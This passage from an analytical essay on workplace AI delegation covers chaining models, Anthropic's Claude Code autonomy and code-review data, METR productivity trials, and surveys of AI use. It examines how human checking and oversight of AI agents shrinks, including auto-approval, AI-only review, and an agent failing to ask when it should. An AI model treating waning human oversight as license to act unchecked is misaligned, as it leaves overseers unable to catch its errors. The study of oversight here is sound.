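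The other reply is that AI which fails three times in four is a poor guide to good AI. If it succeeded at each of the three steps 95% of the time, only 1.6% of the results the same checker passed would be faulty. But this assumes that the chain's length is fixed, and the firm in the model does not keep it fixed. Demirer and colleagues describe a simple rule that comes reasonably close to the best arrangement, in which the firm keeps adding steps while the chain's overall chance of success stays above one half. A firm that followed this rule would use better AI to build longer chains instead of reducing errors. Once the chance of success had fallen to one half, about 9% of the results passed by a checker who misses one failure in ten would be faulty, however good the AI.

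A miss rate of one in ten is also an assumption, and there is no reason for it to stay the same as the chain grows. In the long-run version of the model, firms redesign jobs so that the worker needs only the skill to check the last step, because nobody handles the others. Someone who has never read an invoice may be able to judge whether a letter is well written, but probably not whether it is fair. The model also leaves out whether the worker has any reason to check carefully, which mattered a great deal for the insurance doctors who signed denials in bulk.

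Ruth's supplier email is this kind of failure. The assistant wrote it clearly and politely, but had made a mistake earlier, when working out what the meeting decided. Ruth could not have found that mistake by reading the email for style.

### What the data on AI use show

To test their model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know whether AI could do each task, whether people were using AI for it, and where it came in the sequence of work. For the first, they used ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, in which people judged whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes. For the second, they used the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. They counted a task as done by AI if the index had usable conversations for it, and as manual otherwise. By this measure, AI did about 13% of 17,925 tasks in 872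 occupations.

O*NET does not list an occupation's tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put them in order. They also used a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members record activities in the order that practitioners perform them. The catalogue has 13,482 steps in 525 groups but no information about AI, so the researchers looked for the O*NET task most similar to each step and copied its label if the match was close enough. Only 15% of the steps had such a match, and the researchers treated the rest as manual.

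Each source is weak where the other is strong. In a test on processes whose order was already known, including police fines and hospital care for sepsis, GPT-5-mini put about seven in ten neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with five in ten for guessing. That accuracy is decent but not great for a study of neighbouring tasks.

The model predicts that AI will do tasks in consecutive runs, that it will be more likely to do a task if it also does the tasks on either side, and that it will do less in workflows where the tasks that suit it are scattered.

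| Prediction | O*NET occupations, ordered by GPT-5-mini | Business processes, ordered by practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI does come in runs | Yes. Average run of 1.45 tasks, longer than in shuffled data | Yes. 1.16 steps, against 1.09 when shuffled |
| AI does a task more often if it does the one beside it | Yes. 4 to 6 percentage points more likely, comparing within similar occupations or activities | Not tested, as there were too few comparable steps |
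| Scattered tasks go with less AI use | No clear effect | Yes. 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use for each standard deviation of scatter |

The runs averaged 1.45 tasks, so more than half were a single task, and long chains were rare at the time of these conversations. The researchers expect chains to lengthen as AI improves, and since the index dates from 2025, chains may well be longer already.

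The second result bears most directly on whether a task pulls in its neighbours. It comes from comparing similar tasks in different occupations, such as analysing research data as an astronomer or as a statistical assistant. Controlling only for whether AI could do the task and how many tasks the occupation has, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task just before it, and the same was true of the task just after. Comparing only within a family of occupations or a type of activity reduced the effect to 4 to 6 points, which is still sizeable when AI does only 13% of tasks. Tasks two places away made no clear difference in these narrower comparisons, as one would expect if chains are short.

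The link was weaker, and often too small to tell from chance, among tasks that people mostly hand over outright rather than work through back and forth with Claude. Few tasks fall into that group, so the test has little power. Still, the evidence is thin for the unsupervised work that the model describes.

The two sources disagree on the third prediction. The researchers think the effect shows up in the business processes because practitioners recorded the true order, while GPT-5-mini had to guess it for the occupations. This is plausible, and the effect was negative at all eleven settings they tried for how closely a step must match an O*NET task, but its size varied from −0.63 at one setting to −0.11 at another. The paper's abstract reports the prediction as confirmed and does not mention that it failed for the occupations.

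None of this shows that handing over one task causes people to hand over the next, and Demirer and colleagues say they are reporting associations. Neighbouring tasks tend to be alike, so people might use AI for both without either choice affecting the other. For example, someone who drafts a press release then edits it, and a chatbot that is good at drafting is also good at editing. To test for a causal effect, researchers would need to find a firm that gave AI one task in a workflow for reasons unrelated to the other tasks, and then see whether it handed over the tasks on either side.

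The data also come from one period, so they cannot show a chain growing. Nor do they show a chain in the model's sense. The index records that people used Claude for a task and for its neighbour, but these could be different people in different firms. It does not record whether anyone put the two tasks into one request or skipped a check between them. The results fit the model, but they would also fit if everyone checked the output of every task.

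### O-ring jobs

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give a different reason why automating one task affects the others. Their model links tasks through the worker's time and includes no sequence or checking. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 to describe production where one bad part ruins the whole. As the aleximas newsletter explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply together, and a worker does a task better the more time she gives it. When a machine takes over one task, she spreads the freed time over the rest and does them better.

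As an illustration, suppose a worker divides eight hours among four tasks. The quality of each task is half the hours she spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. With two hours for each task, every quality is 1 and output is 1. If a machine does one task at quality 1, she has 2.67 hours for each of the other three, which raises their quality to 1.33 and output to 2.37. If machines do two tasks at quality 1, she has four hours for each of the other two, and output is 2 × 2 = 4. The first machine therefore adds 1.37 to output and the second adds 1.63. If each machine costs 1.45 to rent, renting one loses money and renting two makes a profit. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption, and it is another way for a task to go to a machine only because a second task goes with it.

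In the O-ring model, automation lets the worker concentrate on the remaining tasks, whereas in the chaining model she sees less and less of the work. Gans and Goldfarb find that her income can rise in the O-ring model. That model is therefore the better argument that growing delegation is sensible, as long as she spends the freed time on the tasks she still does. It also gives a reason for holding back, because a task the machine does badly lowers the value of everything the worker does well.

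Neither model accounts for which tasks a worker likes. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that firms can have a reason to automate exactly the tasks that workers want to keep. An employer who pays by the hour can set a minimum time for each task, but cannot stop people from spending longer on the ones they enjoy. Automating an enjoyable task limits the time they can spend on it. More flexible salaried contracts remove this motive.

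Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, argues that doing one task often makes people better at related ones. Workers may therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and little changes when machines can do only the first few tasks in a group. Once machines can do most of the group, there is less reason for people to keep the rest, and it becomes efficient to automate them all.

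Writing the minutes may have been a task like that for Ruth, because it meant going back over what the meeting had decided. That was the one thing she needed to know in September to see that the email was wrong.

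## Software engineers at an AI company

To see delegation grow, researchers need to follow one workplace over time. Software engineers are good subjects because they took up AI agents early and their tools log what the agents do. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and ran an automated analysis of 200,000 Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Claude Code is an AI agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands.

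Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its staff are not typical users. The survey was not anonymous, so some may have been kinder to Claude than they would have been otherwise. About half of the respondents answered a notice on the company's chat channels, and only 31% of the 207 people the researchers contacted directly replied. People with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to answer. Anthropic acknowledges all this. The logs are more reliable than the survey because they record what people did rather than what they remember.

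### What the engineers handed over

Staff mostly gave Claude tasks that were self-contained, easy to check, or unimportant enough that rough code would do. They also used it for simple work in areas they knew little about. They kept tasks that would take longer to explain than to do. They also tended to hand over boring tasks, and one engineer reported being less likely to use Claude the more exciting a task was.

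It makes sense to hand over work that is easy to check, and programmers can do this more readily than most office workers because running code often shows quickly whether it works. But the engineers also handed over some of the checking. They mentioned testing and documentation as useful but tedious work that they now did with Claude. If Claude writes a feature and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

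On average, staff said that they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude. The question contrasted this with work they would have enjoyed, so by their own account more than half of the work was enjoyable, and the handover had gone well beyond chores. The survey did not cover how much of their whole job they disliked, so it can't show whether they gave Claude a disproportionate share of the chores.

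Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. This work included nice-to-have dashboards, experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand, and small repairs to old code, which they called "papercuts". Delegation can therefore grow without taking tasks from people, though someone still has to check the extra work.

In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, more than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. The figure is imprecise. The survey did not define "fully delegate", so some people may have taken it to mean no checking at all while others allowed for a quick look. The lowest available answer was 0–20%, so people who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as people who could delegate a fifth. The survey asked staff to forecast the figure for a year ahead but not to estimate it for a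 year earlier, so it can't show a trend.

### How the boundary moved

The other measures do have an earlier value.

| | Earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that involved Claude (survey) | 28%, recalled from a year before | 59% |
| Longest run of actions without human input, on average (logs) | 9.8 in February 2025 | 21.2 |
| Times the person stepped in with a message, per session (logs) | 6.2 in February 2025 | 4.1 |
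| Average difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 (logs) | 3.2 in February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Sessions spent building new features (logs) | 14.3% in February 2025 | 36.9% |
| Sessions spent on design or planning (logs) | 1.0% in February 2025 | 9.9% |

Over six months, Claude Code's tasks got harder, the number of actions it took in a row roughly doubled, and people sent it fewer messages.

The planning figure matters most, because staff consistently told interviewers that they kept high-level thinking and design for themselves. It does not prove that they had given these up, since an engineer who asks Claude for three possible designs and picks one has used it for planning but still made the decision. The logs also record shares of use, not amounts. Still, a tenfold rise in the share for work that people say they keep is a large change. Many staff called the boundary a "moving target" that they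 renegotiated as the models improved.

One engineer's comparison with Google Maps suggests that the handover can grow gradually, rather than through a deliberate decision. At first the engineer used the map only for unfamiliar routes, which was like asking Claude to write SQL, a database language the engineer did not know, but not Python, which the engineer did. Then the engineer began using it for routes that were familiar except for the last mile. Now the engineer uses it "all the time, even for my daily commute", takes whatever turning it suggests, and trusts that it has considered the options. The engineer said their use of Claude Code had grown in the same way.

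This is a good description of how trust grows, and the trust is mostly reasonable, because the map kept getting the driver there. The driver first relied on the map where they were least able to check the route, and ended up relying on it for a route they could easily have checked but no longer did. But a wrong turning usually becomes obvious within minutes, whereas a bad software design can go unnoticed for months. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior colleague might suggest, and thought that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Some staff worried that they would lose that experience by delegating.

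The agent's work also appears to have improved. In later data on its own staff, Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, people should correct it less often. However, Claude judged whether each session succeeded, and it may have missed the same flaws the engineers missed.

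### Approving less and interrupting more

Those later data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which mainly covers the company's customers. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. On the ladder of delegation, these users had moved from approving actions to watching them.

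Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, who had around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users decide at every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because approving every step is tiring and people do it badly. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on the product. Wu used to read every permission request extremely carefully and often refused, while Shihipar said "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow". A person who presses yes forty times an hour is probably not supervising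 much, and might do better to watch for the few actions that matter.

The less comforting explanation is that experienced users look less. When approval is automatic, nobody sees an action before it happens, and users can interrupt only if they are watching. Claude ran without interruption in about 91% of experienced users' turns, but the logs don't show whether those users were watching and satisfied or not watching at all.

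Some interruptions are supervision, and others are closer to giving up on a slow tool. In Anthropic's sample, people stopped Claude to correct it or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to carry on alone.

Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt. A later Anthropic study found that a novice's instruction set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. That study measured how well people knew the task, not how long they had used the tool, so the two results can only be combined roughly. But if turns lengthened with experience in the same proportion, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though interruptions per turn nearly doubled.

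Several other things could produce the rise in automatic approval without anyone's trust changing:

- Everyone starts with approval switched on. Some of the rise is people setting up the product as they would have wanted it on the first day.
- Only people who liked Claude Code enough to keep using it reach 750 sessions. Cautious people who gave up after 20 drop out of the comparison.
- Models improved during the months the data cover, so a person's later sessions often ran on a better model than their first.

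Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which would account for some of the extra interruptions.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which is Anthropic's best evidence that better models were not the only cause. The company thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users arrived.

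Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It may be right, but it sells the models, and how long people let an agent run does not measure how well the agent worked.

Among companies that build their own products on Claude, some human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply. Anyone hoping that people check hard work more closely than easy work would still find this discouraging. The pattern is less worrying because only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, and Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent that chooses when to ask may fail to ask when it should, as Ruth's assistant did.

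### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

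This looks like the division of labour that Anthropic's staff described in 2025, with people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. It is harder to tell whether that division is lasting, because Anthropic reports one average for the seven months and not whether people's share of planning rose or fell. Claude's 30% share of planning matters because planning includes deciding what counts as finished, and someone who lets the agent decide that has handed over part of the checking along with the work. In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, each instruction set off about 16 actions, twice as many as when the person kept control of execution.

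The study's best evidence that growing delegation is good sense is that people who knew the subject of the task well set off longer chains of actions per instruction and also succeeded more often. Novices reached a verified success, meaning one backed by hard evidence such as code passing its tests, in 15% of sessions, against 28–33% for everyone from intermediate upwards. If delegation were mostly carelessness, the people who handed over most per instruction would probably do worse. The difference in success held when Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and value in the same month. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. It counted precise instructions as a sign of expertise, and a session that is going well may make its user look more expert.

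The mix of work also changed. Repairing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes putting it into service, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. The growth in operating software resembles the pull of neighbouring tasks in the chaining model, since putting code into service comes straight after writing it. The new mix also includes more work where mistakes reach other people sooner.

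People may keep the task of planning for reasons other than being better at it. For Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, researchers picked 129 moments when a colleague had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Picking moments when the human went wrong favours the models, and on 127 moments when the human's choice was strong, they did better only about 20% of the time. Even so, planning is starting to look like a task in Shao and colleagues' Red Light Zone, which people keep because they want to.

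### Who reads the code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that such percentages depend on whether one counts code such as single-use scripts, and that they are a poor guide to how much faster engineers work. They are a better guide to how much code now has to be read by someone who did not write it. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day in May 2026 as in 2024.

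Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it joins the shared code. According to Anthropic's product announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), the company's reviewers could not keep up and skimmed many requests, so it set teams of AI agents to look for bugs in nearly every one. The share of requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as wrong. In one case the agents caught a one-line change that would have stopped users logging in to a service. The engineer involved said that they would not have spotted the problem.

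Here delegation increased checking. The fair comparison is with what human reviewers actually did before, and they made substantive comments on about one request in six.

People's part in the review then shrank. In March, Anthropic said that its agents would not approve changes because that was "still a human call". In a talk reported by O'Reilly, Wu said that the human reviewer of most requests skimmed for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumed that someone or something had already checked whether the code worked. For now, engineers still had to understand every line they submitted. By July, she was telling Willison that AI fully reviewed some changes to the "outer layers" of the product, while a named owner still read every change to its core. She said the aim was a world where "humans don't need to be in the loop".

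People decided on this handover, so it was not delegation drift. Wu described a process lasting more than six months. Humans first reviewed everything, and the team dropped human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching 100% of the issues in them. When a change broke something, the team added that change to the tests that any new version of the reviewer has to pass. Few other workplaces in this field have as careful a process.

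The weak point is the 100% figure, which the team could measure only while people were still reading those files. Once people stop, the team learns of a missed bug only when something breaks, and some flaws, such as a security hole that nobody has yet exploited, break nothing for a long time. *When AI builds itself* includes a test of the reviewer on past failures, in which it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. Human reviewers had missed all of those bugs, so the AI is a useful addition. But the test did not measure how many bugs people catch that the AI would miss, which a team needs to know before it removes the human reviewers.

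The AI also increasingly writes the code. Wu said that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's chat channels, was submitting 65% of her product team's successful pull requests. A team can tell it to watch for bug reports and propose fixes without being asked. It can tag the engineer who last worked on that part of the code, and for a small fix in the outer layers, that tag may be the only time a person hears about it.

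Outside Anthropic, the records are public but harder to interpret. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Within the same projects, however, agents' requests were slightly more likely than people's to have had a review.

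| Pull requests in the same projects | By AI agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer (calculated from the counts of Duma and colleagues) | 30% | 31% |
| Only human reviewers, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that gave an AI agent an instruction | 26% | 2% |

People took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent wrote the code, but who else took part and what people said differed. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' code told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing test. A person may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or instead of doing so. The counts also leave out people who read a change and accepted it without comment, but they include a bare "looks good" as human review.

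Other studies of GitHub had mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, perhaps because the agents' were smaller, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code, so reviewers are not approving everything without scrutiny. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects accepted 45% of pull requests that only AI had reviewed, against 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Part of that gap may arise because people choose to review changes they already want.

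According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects now generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it, keep a human involved and remain accountable.

Amazon may have tightened its sign-off on AI-assisted code changes after outages, though it denies this. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recounts that Amazon's shop had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour one that kept customers from checking out. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a *Financial Times* report that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" with AI-assisted changes among the causes. The newspaper also reported that senior engineers would have to sign off such changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon replied that there was no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI-written code had caused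 none of them. Tech Brew (2026) reports a similar dispute over an earlier outage, which took down part of Amazon's cloud service for 13 hours in December. The *Financial Times* blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, and Amazon blamed people.

Even if Amazon did adopt the rule, people could sign off on changes without reading them. Wu gave this as a reason for doing the opposite at Anthropic, where the engineer who submits a change is responsible for it from start to finish, including any later bugs. Otherwise, she said, junior engineers send out many requests and senior ones end up "drowning in AI-generated stuff" that may not have proper tests.

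### Whether developers can judge the gain

Much of this growth rests on engineers' sense that AI makes them faster, and that sense has been badly wrong before. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. It decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. According to Willison's summary, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Someone who misjudges the gain by that much will keep handing over work they could do faster themselves.

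The slowdown finding is out of date. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thinks the trial probably understated the gain because of who took part.

The newer self-reports are far higher. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents put the gain in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, since people also use AI for things that were hardly worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In a March 2026 poll at Anthropic, the typical researcher reported producing about four times as much as without AI. By October the figure was around 12 times, according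 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and individual speed gains do not carry over to a whole company. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds. But it also had access to Anthropic's internal data, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025 and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The engineers are probably right that delegating work to AI helps, but wrong about how much it helps.

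At other companies, the extra code does not always reach the product. O'Reilly reports an analysis by CircleCI, whose software tests and assembles other firms' code. Activity on CircleCI's system rose by 59%, but the typical team added 7% less to the main version of its product.

More developers refused to take part in METR's repeat trial than in its first because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. The lower pay probably put some off as well. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One compared this to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers typically had ten years' experience, most of it from before these tools existed.

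## How AI use spreads between colleagues

An employee who starts using AI also affects colleagues, who may have to read its output, keep up with its pace or learn the same tool. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied this at a US technology company with about 200 employees, and published early findings in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. The company did not require anyone to use AI. According to Tech Brew, it provided subscriptions and left workers to find uses for them.

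Ye told Laura Counts, of Berkeley's business school, that she watched people work, sat in on their meetings, and interviewed more than 40 of them about what had changed since AI arrived and what they now tried that they would not have before. The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025, with visits two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Ye says she and Ranganathan began with no fixed hypothesis about whether AI would add to people's work or reduce it.

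### The cycle at the Berkeley company

AI made some tasks faster and almost any task easier to start. People sent prompts at lunch, before meetings, or in the evening when an idea came to them. They also ran AI in the background while reviewing code or drafting documents.

Employees took on work that had belonged to someone else. Product managers, who normally decide what a product should do and leave the building to engineers, began writing code. Landymore reports in *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI* that some employees also did work they would normally have outsourced, or that would have justified hiring someone. They did this willingly, because doing more felt possible and often rewarding.

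Some of the extra work fell to engineers, who spent more time correcting AI-generated code that colleagues passed to them. Product managers who could not program could get code from an AI system but could not judge it, so engineers had to check it even though they had not chosen to delegate anything.

Expectations then rose. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an implicit pressure that workers felt when they saw everyone doing more. This pressure can build without a manager asking for more work. If Ruth sends her follow-up emails ten minutes after a meeting, a colleague who takes a day looks slow, even if the colleague's emails are better. To keep up, people relied on AI more, which led them to attempt more and so added to their work. One employee had hoped to save time but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

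The company decided only to buy the tools. Nobody decided that product managers should write code, so this was delegation drift, even though the engineers' repairs show that some checking survived. It is less clear how long that checking would last. Ye warns that constant switching and too little rest can impair judgement and increase errors, but she predicted this and did not measure it. Her description of the cycle was also more careful than some of the headlines. She said in the interview that expectations "can gradually reset" and that a vicious cycle "can form".

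An eight-month study of one firm can show how such a cycle works, but not how common it is. Larger data sets are consistent with parts of the cycle. ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computer use, compared 9,140 office workers at 467 firms between April and September 2026. InfoCom's *ActivTrak* (2026) reports that the working day averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours among groups of AI users and 7.6 hours among non-users. The difference may exist only because people with too much to do are more likely to use AI. LSE and Protiviti's *AI at work* (2026), a survey of 3,001 professional employees in many countries, found that AI users put 72% of the time they saved into other work. Half of those who saved time used it to take on new responsibilities or projects.

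### Four ways that AI reaches the next desk

AI use spreads when workers copy their colleagues or use AI without approval, and when employers supply AI tools or order workers to use them. These routes differ mainly in who makes the decision.

AI use can also spread by imitation, even when employees are free to choose. The Berkeley company is the best example, because its staff could choose whether to use AI and still felt pushed by what their colleagues were producing. The worry seems to be widespread. In the survey by LSE and Protiviti, 48% of employees feared being judged for using AI too little, and only 20% for using it at all. Someone who hands over a task for this reason may neither dislike the task nor trust the AI.

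Unsanctioned use starts with one worker using a private account. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old shop assistant at Home Depot, an American hardware chain. About once an hour he asks an AI assistant on his own phone about electrical supplies he does not know well, because otherwise "there would be a lot of shrugged shoulders". Home Depot's rules may allow this, but the company probably has no record of what the AI told him or what he told the customer.

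Survey figures give a rough minimum for how many people work this way. In February 2026 the polling firm Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees. Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports that 50% used AI in their job at least a few times a year, but only 41% said that their organisation had introduced it. At least 9% were therefore using AI that, as far as they knew, their employer had not introduced, though some of them may have overlooked an official tool. HR Dive quotes Gallup giving two explanations for a gap in an earlier survey: employees used personal tools, or they did not know their employer's strategy.

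Employers can also turn private use into official use. Joyce Hatzidakis, a Californian art teacher whom The Independent interviewed, began by using ChatGPT to improve the tone of her messages to parents. She switched to Google's Gemini when her school district adopted it, and now also uses it for recommendation letters, because "there's only so many ways to say a kid is ...". She seems to have chosen these tasks herself. She rereads her messages to parents and has the AI revise any that are not right. But a recommendation letter needs more than the right tone, because its reader wants to know what the teacher thinks of the student.

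Employers also influence AI use by explaining it. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees. Those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. The cause could run the other way, since heavy users may pay more attention to the strategy. Among people who changed jobs, frequent AI use was associated with more burnout when they saw no clear strategy, and a clear strategy offset most of the difference. The Berkeley company supplied tools and left the rest to its staff, so some of the strain there may have come from the lack of guidance rather than from AI itself.

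Workers have the least choice when their employer mandates AI use. For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic interviewed 58 of its business customers. Five of them had dismissed employees who refused to use AI, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary of the report, *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. The share is likely to be lower elsewhere, because companies that buy AI and agree to talk to its maker about it are probably keener on it than most.

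Appraisals are a gentler form of pressure to use AI. TechRadar's *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* reports on a survey by monday.com, which sells work management software, and describes employers that assess the prompts employees write alongside their usual results. In the same survey, 45% of UK bosses admitted to drafting performance reviews with a chatbot, so AI may be helping to judge how well some people use AI. Scoring employees on AI use risks rewarding them for handing over a task whether or not AI suits it. Careful checking earns them no credit and may look like reluctance to use AI.

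### Tasks that used to go to a colleague

If these pressures are causing drift across the country, national surveys should show AI doing more of each task and people checking less. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, has the most detailed figures on individual tasks. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common tasks from O*NET. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses, so AI enthusiasts could not volunteer for it.

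Twenty per cent said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common was data analysis, named by 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading documents (5.7%) and record-keeping (5.3%). This fits Anthropic's customer interviews, in which nine of the 58 firms had cut outsourcing because of AI. It also shows that tasks people had already delegated often move from a person to AI. A manager who used to ask an assistant to summarise a report and now asks a chatbot has not given up any of her own work, though she may have lost a reader who would have noticed that the report was out of date.

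However, AI rarely did most of a task. Full or nearly full handover was most common in designing software, at 10% of the people who do it, and stayed below 7% for every other task. These figures and the 7.1% of *all* respondents who said that AI had taken over data analysis from someone else can both be true, because that question covered the respondent's whole team and only the part of the work that the team used to pass on. Still, the apparent conflict suggests that the 20% depends heavily on how people understood the question.

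Wanting to be rid of a dull task is evidently not enough to make workers hand it to AI. Among people who do each task, 57% used AI to design software but only 25% used it to maintain records, the lowest share of the ten tasks, even though record-keeping was among the tasks that WORKBank respondents most wanted automated. One likely reason is that records often sit in company databases that a chatbot cannot reach, whereas code is text that anyone can paste into it.

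Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5%. The 66% doesn't necessarily mean workers were careless, because good output needs little editing, and a person can read a page closely and change one word. Workers used only 6% of outputs with no change, so in most cases somebody edited the text. That is weak evidence of checking in the sense used here. For example, Ruth could have corrected a name in the supplier email and still missed what was wrong with it.

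### More use, but of what?

Epoch's survey covers a single point in time, but Gallup has asked US employees about AI at work since 2023, when 21% used it at least a few times a year. In the survey Gallup published in November 2026, which covered 21,648 employees, that figure was 53%, with 32% using AI several times a week and 16% daily. These numbers come from *الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يقلل وقت العمل كما تتوهم*, a report on the survey in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

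*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing, and most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. According to Okaz, 52% of frequent users spent less time gathering information and 47% spent less time on drafts, while 21% spent more time checking and correcting AI's output. The other 79% may be checking quickly or not checking at all, and their answers don't show which.

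Rising expectations, which are part of the Berkeley cycle, are common in Gallup's data, though most workers do not report them. Among employees whose organisations have adopted AI, 29% said that employers now expected more work from them. Among frequent users, 36% said so, and 33% felt pressure to use AI just to keep pace.

Other surveys also show growth in use, though their totals differ because they count different things. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a national tracker in which 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. In the same tracker, AI use accounted for only 6.3% of working hours. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 55% of US workers do not use AI even monthly, and that the 9% who save at least eight hours a week account for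 more than half of all the hours saved. If drift is under way, it is probably concentrated in a small part of the workforce.

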